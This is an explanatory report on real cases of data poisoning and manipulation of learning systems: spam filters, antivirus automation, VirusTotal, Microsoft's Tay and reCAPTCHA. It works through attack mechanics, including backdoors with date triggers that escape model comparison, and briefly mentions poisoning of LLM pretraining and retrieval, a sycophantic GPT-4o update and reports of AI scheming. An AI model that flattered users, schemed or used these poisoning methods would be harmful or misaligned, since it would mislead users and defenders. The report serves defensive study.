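# How outsiders have manipulated AI systems through the data they learn from: the documented precedents

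## How AI systems learn from outsiders, and what counts as a precedent

A machine-learning system is a computer program that gets part of its behaviour from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A spam filter can learn which words mark junk mail from messages that people have already sorted. A shopping site guesses what a customer will like from what other customers clicked and rated. A chatbot runs on a language model, which learns to predict and produce text from large amounts of existing text, most of it from the public web. Strangers supply much of this data, and some of them care a great deal about what the system does. Spammers want their mail delivered, and sellers want their products to rank above their rivals'.

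Researchers call the study of such manipulation adversarial machine learning. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the field's first major work to 2004, when experiments showed that a few careful changes of wording could fool spam filters. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the closest to an official vocabulary. Its most relevant term here is data poisoning, which means placing material in training data, or in feedback used for training, so that the system learns something the attacker wants.

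### Four ways in

The most obvious way for outsiders to manipulate a model is through its training data, the examples from which it learns its behaviour. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes passive from active manipulation of this data. A passive attacker puts material on the web and waits for an automated collector to pick it up. An active attacker sends samples directly to the system that gathers them, for instance by sending emails to a spam filter or talking to a chatbot that learns from its conversations.

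Language models are exposed mainly to the passive kind, because pretraining, the first and largest stage of their training, runs mostly on text collected from the web. Many training sets start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Common Crawl says it adds several billion new pages a month. A planted page may still not reach a model, because the crawler favours domains that other sites link to often, and because, according to the Mozilla Foundation, AI builders train on filtered versions of the archive.

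If the page does get through, deleting it afterwards does not change a model that has already trained on it. Copies may also remain available to developers. Skrenta (2025), writing as Common Crawl's executive director, explained in *Setting the Record Straight* that the foundation cannot edit its archive files after publication without breaking their integrity. Instead, it filters unwanted addresses out of later crawls and hides them in its public search tools. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* relays a finding by The Atlantic that none of the archive's content files appeared to have changed since 2016. That dispute concerned publishers who wanted their articles removed, but a developer who downloads an old crawl also gets any propaganda pages it captured, even if they have since been deleted from the web. Later training does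 not reliably remove the effect either. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which behaviour planted through a small fraction of the pretraining text survived fine-tuning, the smaller training stages that shape how a pretrained model responds.

Outsiders also teach systems through feedback signals, which are user actions, such as clicks, ratings or "not spam" reports, that a system counts or learns from. OpenAI confirmed in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it uses feedback from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers to shape its models. An update in April 2025 showed how much this feedback can matter when it made the chatbot markedly more flattering and more ready to endorse users' doubts and anger. According to the company's explanation, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the update had added a reward signal (a score that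 determines which answers training makes more likely) based on those thumbs, and the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. What a model learns this way stays in it until the developer retrains it or, as OpenAI did, goes back to an earlier version.

A trending list or an average star rating may involve no learning, only a calculation from users' clicks or ratings. A network of fake accounts, run by one party to look like independent users, can push an item up such a list. Once the platform deletes the accounts and recounts, the item drops again, though it keeps any clicks it got from real users while near the top. Many recommendation systems, however, fit a model to the same ratings. Goldblum and colleagues describe research attacks in which fake users' ratings led such a system to promote a chosen product to real customers. Deleting the fake accounts does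 not remove this distortion, which lasts until the operator refits the model without their ratings.

The newest opening is retrieval, in which a chatbot fetches web pages as it answers. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish control of training data from control of the documents a model reads at run time, and they note in their glossary that retrieval can change a system's knowledge without retraining. A page's influence normally ends when the page disappears or the search engine stops returning it, but an AI agent may copy what it read into long-term memory, and a crawler may collect the page for a future training set.

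Researchers often use "poisoning" for attacks on retrieved material too. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, covers attacks that plant a very small number of texts in a retrieval database and succeed without any training. This looser usage blurs the distinction between learning a false claim and retrieving one, which matters in practice. A chatbot that repeats a false page it has just fetched may have learned nothing false, and taking down the page may fix the problem. A user usually cannot tell from the answer alone whether the claim came from the model or a page.

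### Poisoning, evasion and one word in a spam filter

Evasion means shaping a single input so that an already trained system misjudges it, and the system does not learn from that input. Spammers used evasion for years. Biggio and Roli recount how spammers misspelled suspicious words and padded their messages with innocent ones, moved the text into attached images in 2005, and later added random noise to the images when filters began to read them. People have also tried to evade face recognition. Vassilev and colleagues report that the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, some by people wearing masks or holding up pictures of someone else. None of this required access to training data, which helps explain why real-world evasion is easier to document than poisoning.

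A small calculation shows how poisoning differs. Robinson, in *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem*, proposed a way to score each word that several open-source filters went on to use:

score of a word = rate in spam ÷ (rate in spam + rate in good mail)

In an invented example, a spam filter has trained on 100 spam messages and 100 good ones. The word "invoice" appears in 2 of the spam messages and 20 of the good ones, so its score is 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.20), or 9%, and the filter treats it as a sign of good mail. An attacker then sends 50 more spam messages, each containing "invoice". The owner files them as spam and the filter retrains. The word now appears in 52 of 150 spam messages (34.7%) and still in 20% of good ones, so its score rises to 0.347 ÷ (0.347 + 0.20), or 63%.

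Every label is correct, and nobody broke into anything. The attacker relied only on the filter learning from incoming mail. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, a study of the SpamBayes filter by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, starts from the same assumption.

Under this formula, even an endless stream of such messages could not raise the word's score above 83%, because the word still appears in a fifth of the good mail. The filter also combines the scores of many words, so a serious attacker has to fill each message with ordinary vocabulary. Robinson's formula also corrects for rare words by pulling a score towards 50% when the filter has seen the word only a few times. With the starting values he suggests, the two scores in the example become 11% and 63%. The correction guards against flukes but does almost nothing against an attacker who sends 50 messages.

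In the same mailbox, a spammer attempting evasion would guess that "invoice" has a low score and add the word to an advertisement to get it delivered. This doesn't change the table of scores. But if the recipient marks the advertisement as spam and the filter retrains, the advertisement becomes training data and slightly raises the score of "invoice", even though nobody intended that.

### What poisoners want

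*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) sorts poisoning by its aim into indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor attacks. An indiscriminate attack degrades the whole system. Against the spam filter, it would raise the scores of so many everyday words that good mail went to the junk folder and the owner switched the filter off. Vassilev and colleagues call this availability poisoning and point out that operators can usually detect it by watching ordinary measures of accuracy, which fall sharply.

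Targeted poisoning changes one result or a handful. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who sends a customer spam that mentions a competitor's name, products and staff, so that the customer's spam filter blocks the competitor's bid. The rest of the customer's mail arrives as before, and the filter's overall accuracy barely changes. Poisoning a recommendation system to raise one product's ranking is also targeted.

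A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present in the input. In the early image experiments that Vassilev and colleagues describe, researchers added a small patch to some training pictures and changed those pictures' labels. The classifier then put any picture with the patch into the category they had chosen. The attacker has to plant the examples and later present the trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) assumes an attacker who wants the model to behave normally whenever the trigger is absent, so routine testing is likely to miss the backdoor. Terminology varies between surveys. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) classes backdoors as "integrity" attacks, which it contrasts with availability attacks.

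### How to judge a reported case

Reports of manipulation differ widely in what they can establish, depending largely on who made them. A company that defended its own system has the logs, but it also decides what to publish. Researchers who attacked a live service can describe their method exactly, but they have shown only that an attack is possible, not that any adversary has carried one out. Journalists often see only the system's output. Cinà and colleagues state that poisoning already happens in practice and list examples including Microsoft's chatbot Tay, but their footnotes for those examples lead to four news stories and a blog post, none of them a first-hand account by the company concerned. The cases may still be true, but the explanation that the system learned the bad behaviour from planted data is often an inference by people outside the company.

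Calling an incident an attack requires separate evidence of intent. Cinà and colleagues mention that a Chinese and a Korean chatbot "shared" Tay's fate, but they name no attacker in either case, and a system that learns from the public can pick up ugly language from people who are talking as they normally do. User feedback also helped make a ChatGPT update too flattering, but OpenAI's explanation involves no adversary. That episode is good evidence that outsiders can change a model's behavior through feedback, but it isn't a precedent for an attack.

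It also matters whether the system's behaviour changed or only its input. Fifty strange messages in a mailbox prove that someone attempted manipulation, but it takes something like a score moving from 9% to 63% to prove an effect. Likewise, planted articles in a web archive show only that someone published them and a crawler collected them. Showing anything more requires testing a model trained on that archive. Many alarming reports give evidence only about the input.

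Finally, an episode's duration separates a nuisance from lasting damage, and it is the detail most often missing from reports. The ChatGPT episode is unusually well dated. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the update on April 25 and began to withdraw it on April 28.

### What the record leaves out

Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world, since the attacker needs some control over the training process. They describe three documented cases: Tay, Google's Gmail spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. All three systems kept learning from new outside data. Vassilev and colleagues also counted more than 11,000 papers on adversarial machine learning posted to a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024. Goldblum and colleagues cite a survey in which industry practitioners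 feared poisoning more than any other attack on machine learning. Research volume and fear are poor guides to how often attacks happen. Still, three is a small number of cases, which could mean either that attacks are rare or that they are rarely reported.

The sources of the incident databases give some reason to suspect that the reports are incomplete. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) draws on 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had usable labels. About 95% of those came from public databases of software vulnerabilities, whose entries are advisories and patch notes. The other 342 came from a collection of AI harms built largely on news summaries. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) notes that the AI Incident Database, another common source, takes submissions from journalists, users and researchers. If a company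 notices a burst of false "not spam" reports and simply discards them, the incident may not appear in any of these databases, because it led to neither a software patch nor a news story.

Companies rarely disclose attacks on their own systems, and outsiders have no good way to measure how many go unreported. Research on AI systems that misbehave of their own accord has the same problem. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collected public reports of such behaviour, warns that confidentiality keeps many professional developers from sharing what they see, and that the reports that do become public tend to describe dramatic cases. It concludes that the true rate is almost certainly higher, but that nobody can determine how much higher without the developers' internal data. The same reasoning probably applies to poisoning, though it doesn't justify assuming that many attacks are hidden.

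Some victims will also have failed to notice attacks. In *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026), researchers gave AI agents a research task and access to a poisoned dataset, and the agents flagged the poisoning in only 6% of 450 runs. OpenAI's Codex did best, at 11%. Some agents explained away the surprising results by combining real scientific literature with the dataset's own description. Corporate security teams have other tools, so the 6% is not an estimate of how often companies catch an attack.

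Some kinds of attack are also easier to detect than others. If a spam filter suddenly junks everyone's mail, users complain within hours, but if it blocks a single bid, the bidder just seems not to have replied. A backdoor would leave no incident to report until someone used its trigger.

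## Spam filters and antivirus: attacks reported by the companies that defended against them

Two of the three poisoning cases that Vassilev and colleagues describe involve Gmail's spam filter and VirusTotal. Spam filtering and antivirus companies face paid adversaries every day, and a few have published accounts of the attacks on them.

### Spammers who vote

Gmail's spam filter learns from users who report messages in the junk folder as "not spam", and spammers with accounts can make the same reports. Elie Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, an overview drawn from anti-abuse work at Google, reported that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly mark large amounts of spam as "not spam" to mislead the filter. He counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. The attack that Nelson and colleagues studied on SpamBayes had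 the opposite aim, to make the filter block good mail.

Robinson's word-scoring formula illustrates how this works. Suppose a filter has trained on 10,000 spam messages and 10,000 good ones, and "casino" appears in 40% of the spam and 1% of the good mail. The word's score is 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.01), or 98%. A spammer with 1,000 accounts then sends five casino advertisements to each and reports them all as "not spam". The filter now has 15,000 good messages, of which 5,100 contain "casino". The word's rate in good mail rises to 34% and its score drops to 54%, so the filter treats it as almost neutral in every user's mail.

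Bursztein recommends three defences. The first limits how much any small group of users or internet addresses can contribute to the training data. If the filter in the example counted only one report per account, its training data would include 1,100 casino messages among 11,000 good ones, and the score would fall only to 80%. To reach 54% again, the spammer would need five times as many accounts. A filter can also give less weight to each further report from the same user. However, Bursztein notes that the widespread use of such limits has fed a black market in accounts and addresses.

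The second defence is to compare the newly trained filter with the old one before releasing it, for instance by running both on the same live mail and checking where their results differ. Engineers can also keep a fixed test set of known attacks and normal messages, and refuse to release any filter that misclassifies them.

Gmail combines several classifiers with a reputation system, so a spammer who shifted one component might still not get mail delivered. Bursztein does not report whether or how far the filter shifted in any of the four attempts, or how many accounts or reports they involved. His account is good evidence that spammers thought the attack worth repeating, but it doesn't show whether the attack ever worked.

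*Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) describes an earlier case, based on four months of "not spam" votes at a large web mail provider. Spammers had taken over other people's accounts and were using automated programs to vote "not spam" on incoming spam, so that the computers sending it could keep sending for longer. The researchers' detection method identified 1.1 million accounts as potentially compromised. They reported a false positive rate of 0.17%, where a false positive is an honest account marked as compromised. A cap on each user's votes does little by itself against an attacker with that many accounts, since one vote from each adds up to more than a million.

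When the Russian security company Kaspersky Lab later wrote about attacks on spam filters, the only real campaign it cited was the one Google had reported. *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?*, an article on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, describes the company's test attack on its own DeepQuarantine, a neural network that holds back suspicious emails while the company updates its spam rules. The network trains automatically on the technical headers of customers' mail, using the main spam filter's verdicts as labels. The researchers played an attacker who sends obvious spam with headers that imitate a rival firm's, in order to get the rival's mail held up.

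These imitations had to make up about 5% of the training data before the network showed a strong tendency to quarantine the rival's real mail. In a training set of 100 million emails, that would be 5 million planted ones, which the researchers thought their monitoring would probably detect. When they gave the planted messages a date stamp matching the day of the new model's release, 0.1% was enough, or 100,000 messages in a set of that size. This version was a backdoor that affected only mail arriving on that day.

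The usual measures of accuracy did not change noticeably in either case, so the poisoned model could have passed its tests. The researchers also tried using a date stamp a year ahead as the trigger. Comparing the old and new models side by side could not catch this, because the date was still in the future, and a statistical test the team had designed for the purpose could not catch it either. The researchers also found weaknesses in Bursztein's other two defences. An attacker can send from many hijacked computers, and a fixed test set goes out of date as real mail changes. The team worked inside the company on a model its staff understood thoroughly, and few spammers could match that access or knowledge.

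### How one company's verdict became another's training data

Antivirus products recognise much malware by its signatures, which are patterns or exact fingerprints taken from files already identified as malicious. Criminals produce new malware much faster than analysts can examine it, so antivirus companies automated the work and shared it. According to a 2015 Reuters investigation, published by iTnews as *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, the companies licensed each other's detection engines, swapped samples and sent suspicious files to services such as VirusTotal, which runs each uploaded file through many companies' scanners, displays the results and shares suspicious files with the companies.

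An antivirus company could then use a rival's verdict on a file as a label. *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013) describes how this worked at Microsoft. An automated system received files from customers and other companies, along with those companies' verdicts. It classified the files, wrote signatures and released the signatures to customers. Some systems of this kind mostly matched patterns and were not machine learning in today's sense. But outsiders supplied the examples that determined what the product would block, and often no analyst looked at them first.

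Companies also had a commercial reason to copy one another's detections. Magazines ordered comparisons of antivirus products on as many as a million files, far more than the testers could check by hand. According to Securelist's *On the way to better testing*, testers therefore relied partly on other scanners' results, so a product that correctly passed a harmless file could lose marks because its competitors had flagged it.

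A German computer magazine tested how far this copying went. It made a harmless file, asked Kaspersky Lab to flag it as malicious and uploaded it to VirusTotal, where more than 20 scanners flagged it some months later. Kaspersky Lab then repeated the test with 20 harmless files. It added fake detections for ten of them and uploaded all 20 over several days. Within a week and a half, other companies had flagged all ten, and up to 14 companies had flagged the same file. Kaspersky Lab presented the result to journalists in Moscow in January 2010.

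ESET, a rival that had not flagged any of the files, was unimpressed. *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), published on ESET's site WeLiveSecurity, pointed out that several companies had flagged only one or two of the ten, and that one had marked them merely as "suspicious", and only in its online scanner. Kaspersky Lab accepted that aggressive heuristics (rules of thumb for spotting suspicious code) probably explained some of the detections. The ten files without a fake detection could have shown how many, because other companies had no verdict on them to copy, but Kaspersky Lab's article gives no results for those files.

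ESET also complained that the test might have done lasting harm. At least two products later flagged a trivial program built with the same tools. But the two companies soon said in a joint statement, Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, that they agreed on all the major points and that one company's mistakes could spread to others.

Another Russian antivirus company, Dr.Web, reported a similar result without planting a false verdict. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that the company had sent testing laboratories two slightly modified clean files, which it openly described as harmless. He said that seven products flagged the files immediately and that half of the antivirus products did a week later. His account has no independent confirmation, but it suggests that a few honest mistakes could start a cascade just as well as a planted false verdict.

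### The doctored files

On March 7, 2013, Microsoft's antivirus software began treating three legitimate programs as malware: an installer for a Brother printer, an Epson service and a small file utility. *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder, 2013) reported that the error affected hundreds of thousands of customers and that Microsoft corrected it within eight hours. Dennis Batchelder, who directed the company's anti-malware research, later told Reuters he had needed about six hours to work out the cause.

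A day before the error, hundreds of altered files had entered Microsoft's automated systems. Someone had taken clean programs and inserted fragments of the patterns that Microsoft and other companies used to recognise malware. The system classified the altered files as malicious, but built a signature partly from the clean code around the fragments. The original programs contained the same code, so the signature matched them too, and the antivirus software quarantined them.

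Few published cases of poisoning are documented this fully. Microsoft had the planted files, could explain how they changed the way its product treated other files, and knew how long the error lasted and roughly how many customers it affected.

Batchelder and Jia counted about 300 altered clean files between March 6 and April 12. About 2,000 junk files followed from April 29, apparently built to find weaknesses in the signatures, and they nearly caused another false positive. Microsoft never saw any of the files circulating among ordinary users, but antivirus companies passed them to each other and wrote signatures for them. One of Microsoft's partners copied a faulty signature and repeated the mistake. In August, two of the files turned up in the collection that AV-Test, an independent laboratory, used to rate antivirus products.

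Kaspersky Lab says the same kind of attack had hit it months earlier. Eugene Kaspersky (2015) writes in *The abracadabra of anonymous sources* that the company's products wrongly flagged the Steam games client, the Mail.ru game centre and the Chinese chat program QQ in November 2012. For several months before that, the company had repeatedly received copies of these programs that were slightly modified to include malicious code, and had stored several dozen of them in its malware database. The mistakes began only when the real developers released updates, because the updated programs closely resembled the stored copies.

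Yuval Ben-Itzhak, formerly chief technology officer of the antivirus company AVG, told Reuters that bad samples had arrived in waves, usually four a year, for about four years. The last wave came at the beginning of 2013, and the samples stopped after AVG installed special filters and improved its detection engine. Staff at Avast, another large antivirus company, found doctored network drivers that had been duplicated for different language versions.

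The dates fit poorly with a single campaign. The waves of attacks that AVG reported must have begun around 2009 and ended just before the attacks on Microsoft started, and in October 2013 Batchelder and Jia described their attacker as new. One party may have changed its methods and targets, or several parties may have used the same weakness.

The companies fixed their systems fairly quickly. Microsoft programmed its automation to recognise altered clean files and write only narrow signatures for them, so that the originals would no longer match. It also stopped rewarding detections that rivals had copied, and it wanted companies to vouch for the source of the samples they shared. Virus Bulletin's *VirusTotal project aims to remediate false positives* (2015) reported that by early 2015 the industry had a system for exchanging data about known clean files, and that VirusTotal had begun a project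 to correct false detections of large software makers' products. Security executives told Reuters that year that false positives had become much less of a problem.

### The accusation against Kaspersky

In its August 2015 report, Reuters quoted two unnamed former Kaspersky Lab employees who said the company was behind such attacks. They said it had sabotaged competitors on and off for more than ten years, most heavily between 2009 and 2013. According to them, researchers spent weeks or months at a time learning how rival products worked, then anonymously sent doctored files to VirusTotal. They also said Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks himself, partly to punish companies he accused of copying. They named Microsoft, AVG and Avast among the targets but declined to describe any particular attack in detail.

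Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusation false and said it had never run a secret campaign to trick competitors. It said that its 2010 experiment was a one-time test with harmless files and that it had disclosed the test itself. It also repeated that it was among the victims of the later attacks. Reuters said it had no evidence linking the company to the printer case. Microsoft, AVG and Avast would not comment on the allegation.

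Some competitors doubted the story. The Register (2015) quoted Liam O'Murchu of Symantec, who said his company had investigated the attacks without finding the culprit and did not suspect Kaspersky. Sharov of Dr.Web was unsure that Kaspersky Lab would have deliberately attacked another company, and questioned the timing of the anonymous sources' claims, given the worsening relations between Russia and the United States.

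Two weeks later Reuters published emails that appeared to support its sources. The Moscow Times' version of the story, *Russia's Kaspersky Threatened to 'Rub Out' Rival, E-mail Shows*, quotes messages from 2009 in which Eugene Kaspersky wrote of wanting to hit AVG with "falses" and accused it of poaching his staff. In another he credited a similar trick with helping the company in China in 2002 and 2003. If the emails are real, they show that he considered such an attack and believed one had worked before, but they do not confirm that anyone attacked AVG. Kaspersky Lab (2015) answered that the emails might not be legitimate and that they came from anonymous sources with a hidden agenda.

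The company's claim to be a victim doesn't settle much either, because the company was the accused party and declined to give Reuters copies of the fake samples it had received. But a company caught sabotaging its rivals would have risked its place in the sharing arrangements it also depended on.

A commenter on Bruce Schneier's 2015 post *Did Kaspersky Fake Malware?*, signing as the well-known antivirus researcher Vesselin Bontchev, argued that nobody could aim such an attack at a chosen competitor, because an attacker could not control which piece of a doctored file a given company would turn into a signature. Microsoft's findings weaken this argument somewhat. Batchelder and Jia reported that some files were aimed specifically at Microsoft and exploited a flaw in its automation, so patient probing could evidently improve the odds of hitting a chosen company. Still, they listed a fully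 targeted attack on one company's product as a future danger, not as something they had seen.

People in the industry also proposed motives other than market share. Avast's chief operating officer suspected skilled malware writers of toying with the industry for fun. Participants at a closed meeting in 2013 considered both a rival antivirus company and a powerful unknown attacker who was learning how to keep malware from being detected. Microsoft's 2,000 junk files look more like probing than sabotage, because they were not copies of real products and could have harmed customers only by accidentally matching one. But a saboteur would also need to probe the systems first. Neither the culprit nor the motive has been proved.

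### Mutant ransomware on VirusTotal

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by a US non-profit research organisation, lists a later episode as poisoning. Researchers at the antivirus company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), an entry in a public database of AI vulnerabilities, summarises their investigation. Many samples had appeared on a file-sharing platform for malware researchers within a short time. Their code was between 74% and 98% similar, yet every sample had the same compile time, the timestamp recorded when a program is built. The researchers found that someone had made the samples by running a single original through a tool that automatically rewrites a program's code.

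Many of these mutants did not run, but MITRE reports that several antivirus companies began to classify them as members of the ransomware family, and that the files poisoned the data used to train models to recognise it. Only the labelling was observed, and the damage to the models is an inference. Neither MITRE nor AVID gives the number of files, names the companies or compares a model before and after the poisoning. The labels were not plainly wrong either, because the broken files were still made from ransomware. A model would be harmed only if it began to miss working versions or flag harmless programs that resembled the broken ones, and nobody has reported either.

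The intent is equally uncertain. The first write-up, which keithmanville contributed to an earlier collection of cases (*added VirusTotal case-study*, 2020), credits Christiaan Beek of McAfee with the report and names no suspect. Someone may have wanted to corrupt training data. A criminal may have wanted to see which variants the scanners would miss, though Bursztein describes underground services that offer such testing. It could also have been a curious person trying out a free tool.

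Similar mislabelling can damage a model under controlled conditions. In *Trust Under Siege* (2026), Lan, Demetrio and colleagues hid small pieces of known malware inside harmless Android apps, and on average 20 antivirus engines flagged the results. They then trained malware detectors on data containing such apps. Poisoning 1% of the training set reduced performance by 15% at settings that allow few false positives. Poisoning six files in 40,000 (0.015%) was enough to make a detector reject one chosen harmless app.

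Lan and colleagues attacked models that third parties train on antivirus verdicts. They do not assume that antivirus companies retrain their own main engines this way. They believe they are the first to identify the tactic, although whoever altered the printer files in 2013 relied on much the same principle.

### Where a defender's view ends

Without Microsoft's records, the printer episode would look like another antivirus mistake. Such records are much less useful for identifying an attacker who uploads files anonymously, and the company may not want to try. Batchelder told his staff not to look for the culprit, because the industry had to fix the same weakness no matter who had exploited it.

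Even antivirus companies find it hard to measure the damage. Security executives told Reuters that this is because antivirus software produces false positives for many reasons, and companies often catch them after only a few customers have noticed. Batchelder and Jia searched three months of Microsoft's records for signs that someone had used its products as a weapon, and found six suspicious events but nothing conclusive. Microsoft also looked for forged telemetry (telemetry is the data that customers' computers send back about the files on them) and found none. An attacker could use forged telemetry to make a malicious file look trustworthy. In *Protecting the Protector*, a presentation on Microsoft's defences, Parikh (2018) mentions artificial traffic designed to quickly build a good reputation for a digital certificate.

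Batchelder and Jia wanted competitors to change how they shared files, so they had good reason to describe the attack on Microsoft in detail. Bursztein was advising engineers who build filters, and he recommended giving attackers as little feedback as possible. Spammers could have used a published figure for how far Gmail's filter had moved to check whether their reports were working, so the lack of one is only weak evidence about whether they were.

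## Crowds that tried to spoil a system that learns from the public

Unlike whoever secretly doctored the antivirus samples in 2013, the crowds that targeted Microsoft's chatbot Tay, the word-recognition service reCAPTCHA and DuckDuckGo's AI search summaries posted their plans and celebrated the results on open message boards. Outsiders can therefore trace what the crowds did, sometimes to the minute, but finding out what the systems learned is much harder.

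### Tay and "repeat after me"

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is one of three cases of real-world poisoning that Vassilev and colleagues describe, along with Gmail and VirusTotal. Microsoft released it on Twitter and two messaging services on March 23, 2016. It imitated a 19-year-old American woman, and the company told users that it got smarter the more they talked to it.

The first thread about Tay on the message board 4chan appeared at 11:00 that morning, according to Exploring Possibility Space (2016), a blog whose author searched the board for traces of the attack. For almost six hours people there provoked the bot more or less at random, which got plenty of laughs but, in the blogger's judgment, did not change how it behaved. At about 16:50 a Twitter user discovered that Tay would repeat whatever followed the words "repeat after me", and five minutes later someone posted instructions on 4chan.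 Nobody knows how many people took part in the attack. Tay signed off shortly after midnight. By then it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, according to The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016).

Microsoft deleted many of the worst tweets and explained itself three times in two days. Its first statement, which The Verge printed, suggested that learning was the cause, since it said that as Tay learned, some of its responses were inappropriate and reflected how some people were talking to it. A spokesperson then told eWeek that users had made a coordinated effort "to abuse Tay's commenting skills", which sounds more like misuse of a function (*Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*). On Friday the company's head of research, Peter Lee, apologised in a blog post (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*).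 He admitted a "critical oversight for this specific attack" but, according to Exploring Possibility Space, did not mention the "repeat after me" function. The following week Microsoft put Tay back online by mistake during testing, and Fortune (2016) reported that the bot tweeted rapidly until its account became private.

Tay learned nothing by repeating a sentence on command, so this was not poisoning. It was hardly even evasion, because Tay misjudged nothing and did what the command was for. The blogger guessed that developers had added the function for their own use and forgotten to remove it. Tay had some protection against trolls, including a prepared answer on at least one subject that attracted them, but these precautions did not stop people from dictating sentences to it.

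The Verge found that many of Tay's nastiest posts were echoes of this kind, but not all of them were. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Within 15 hours it called feminism a cult and a cancer, and also said it loved feminism. It made both admiring and hostile remarks about Caitlyn Jenner without being asked to repeat them.

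These replies are the best public evidence that Tay learned from its attackers, but the evidence is weak. A program that imitates many people's sentences will produce contradictions whether or not it learns from attackers. The hostile sentences could have come from that day's trolls or from the public data Microsoft used to train Tay before its release. Exploring Possibility Space considered the Gervais answer a typical mistake for a program that assembles sentences from a large body of text. It had first claimed that dictated phrases entered Tay's system and came back in later conversations, but withdrew the claim after a search for examples found none.

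The attack catalogues describe the Tay incident more firmly as poisoning. *Tay Poisoning*, PromptRiskDB's copy of an entry in MITRE's ATLAS, says attackers used "repeat after me" to skew Tay's dataset, and that Tay then used similar language unprompted with innocent users. The *Case Studies Page* of an earlier catalogue also lists the incident as poisoning, carried out by average Twitter users. Microsoft helped to launch that catalogue, which gives the entry more weight than a newspaper's guess, but the entry cites only Lee's blog post and a magazine article, not internal data. One report in the AI Incident Database says Tay absorbed the trolls' language and gives the Gervais answer as its example.

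Microsoft could check whether Tay's replies to uninvolved users grew more offensive after 16:55, and whether those replies contained phrases that others had dictated. Its public statements include no such comparison. The attack on Tay was clearly coordinated, but it is uncertain whether it poisoned what Tay learned. Only the posts that nobody dictated, a smaller group, could have resulted from poisoning.

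A hobbyist's chatbot offers a clearer example of learning, though on a tiny scale. Exploring Possibility Space quotes a comment in which a programmer signing as bitshepard described a bot that began making racist remarks a day or two after going live. The programmer used the logs to trace the remarks to one abusive user, then left the bot running to see whether it would recover. Months later it made such remarks less often but had not stopped. Nobody has confirmed the story. Still, it links particular inputs to later behaviour and gives some idea of how long the effect lasted, both of which are missing from the public record on Tay.

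### One wrong word for reCAPTCHA

Seven years before Tay, 4chan users had tried to corrupt a system that certainly turned strangers' answers into data. Websites used reCAPTCHA to block automated programs by asking each visitor to type two distorted words. The service already had the correct reading of one word. The other came from a scanned text, and two text-recognition programs had read it differently. A visitor who typed the known word correctly could proceed, and the service counted the other answer as a vote on the unknown word. Once people consistently gave the same reading, the service could use that word to test later visitors.

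The attackers' real target was a 2009 poll in which *Time* magazine asked internet users to rate the world's most influential people. The candidates included 4chan's founder, known as moot. Music Machinery's *Inside the precision hack*, a blog post based on a conversation with an organiser called Zombocom, describes the first phase. Anyone could vote by opening a particular web address, so people wrote programs that opened it repeatedly. One of these, Mooter, could cast about 300 votes a minute and submitted some 10 million in two weeks. *Time* discarded millions of votes and began to require a secret code with each vote, but a member of the group found the secret in the poll's software.

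Zombocom then wrote two scripts, fewer than 200 lines in all, that cast about 5,000 votes a minute. They arranged the top 21 candidates so that the first letters of their names spelled "marblecake, also the game". About a dozen people did the core work, and a thousand or more ran the voting programs.

About two weeks before the poll's results appeared, *Time* added reCAPTCHA, and the programs immediately stopped working. The group tried to write software that could read the distorted words but gave up after a few days. Music Machinery's *moot wins, Time Inc. loses* describes the group's next idea, which was to poison reCAPTCHA's data. Members would type the known word correctly and enter "penis" for the unknown one. If enough scanned words got that label and were reused as known words, a voting program could get through by typing "penis" every time.

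Luis von Ahn, who led the reCAPTCHA project, explained to the blog why this could not work. The service handed out more than 400 million puzzles a week, so 200,000 false entries were far too few to poison it. It showed each unknown word to several random users and counted their answers only if they got the accompanying known word right. He said the group would have needed at least 100 times as many entries to make any progress, and even then it would have faced other defences.

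A hypothetical example shows how much assigning words at random helped protect reCAPTCHA. Suppose it had shown each unknown word to three people and accepted a reading only if all three agreed. If the attackers had made all 200,000 false entries in one week, they would have supplied 0.05% of that week's answers. The chance that all three readers of a given word were attackers would have been 0.0005³, or one in 8 billion. With about 133 million unknown words in circulation, the attackers could not have expected to corrupt even one.

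If the attackers had submitted 100 times as many entries, they would have supplied 5% of the answers and corrupted one word in 8,000, so a program that always typed the false label would still have failed almost every time. But if the attackers could have chosen which words they saw, three of them could have corrupted any word.

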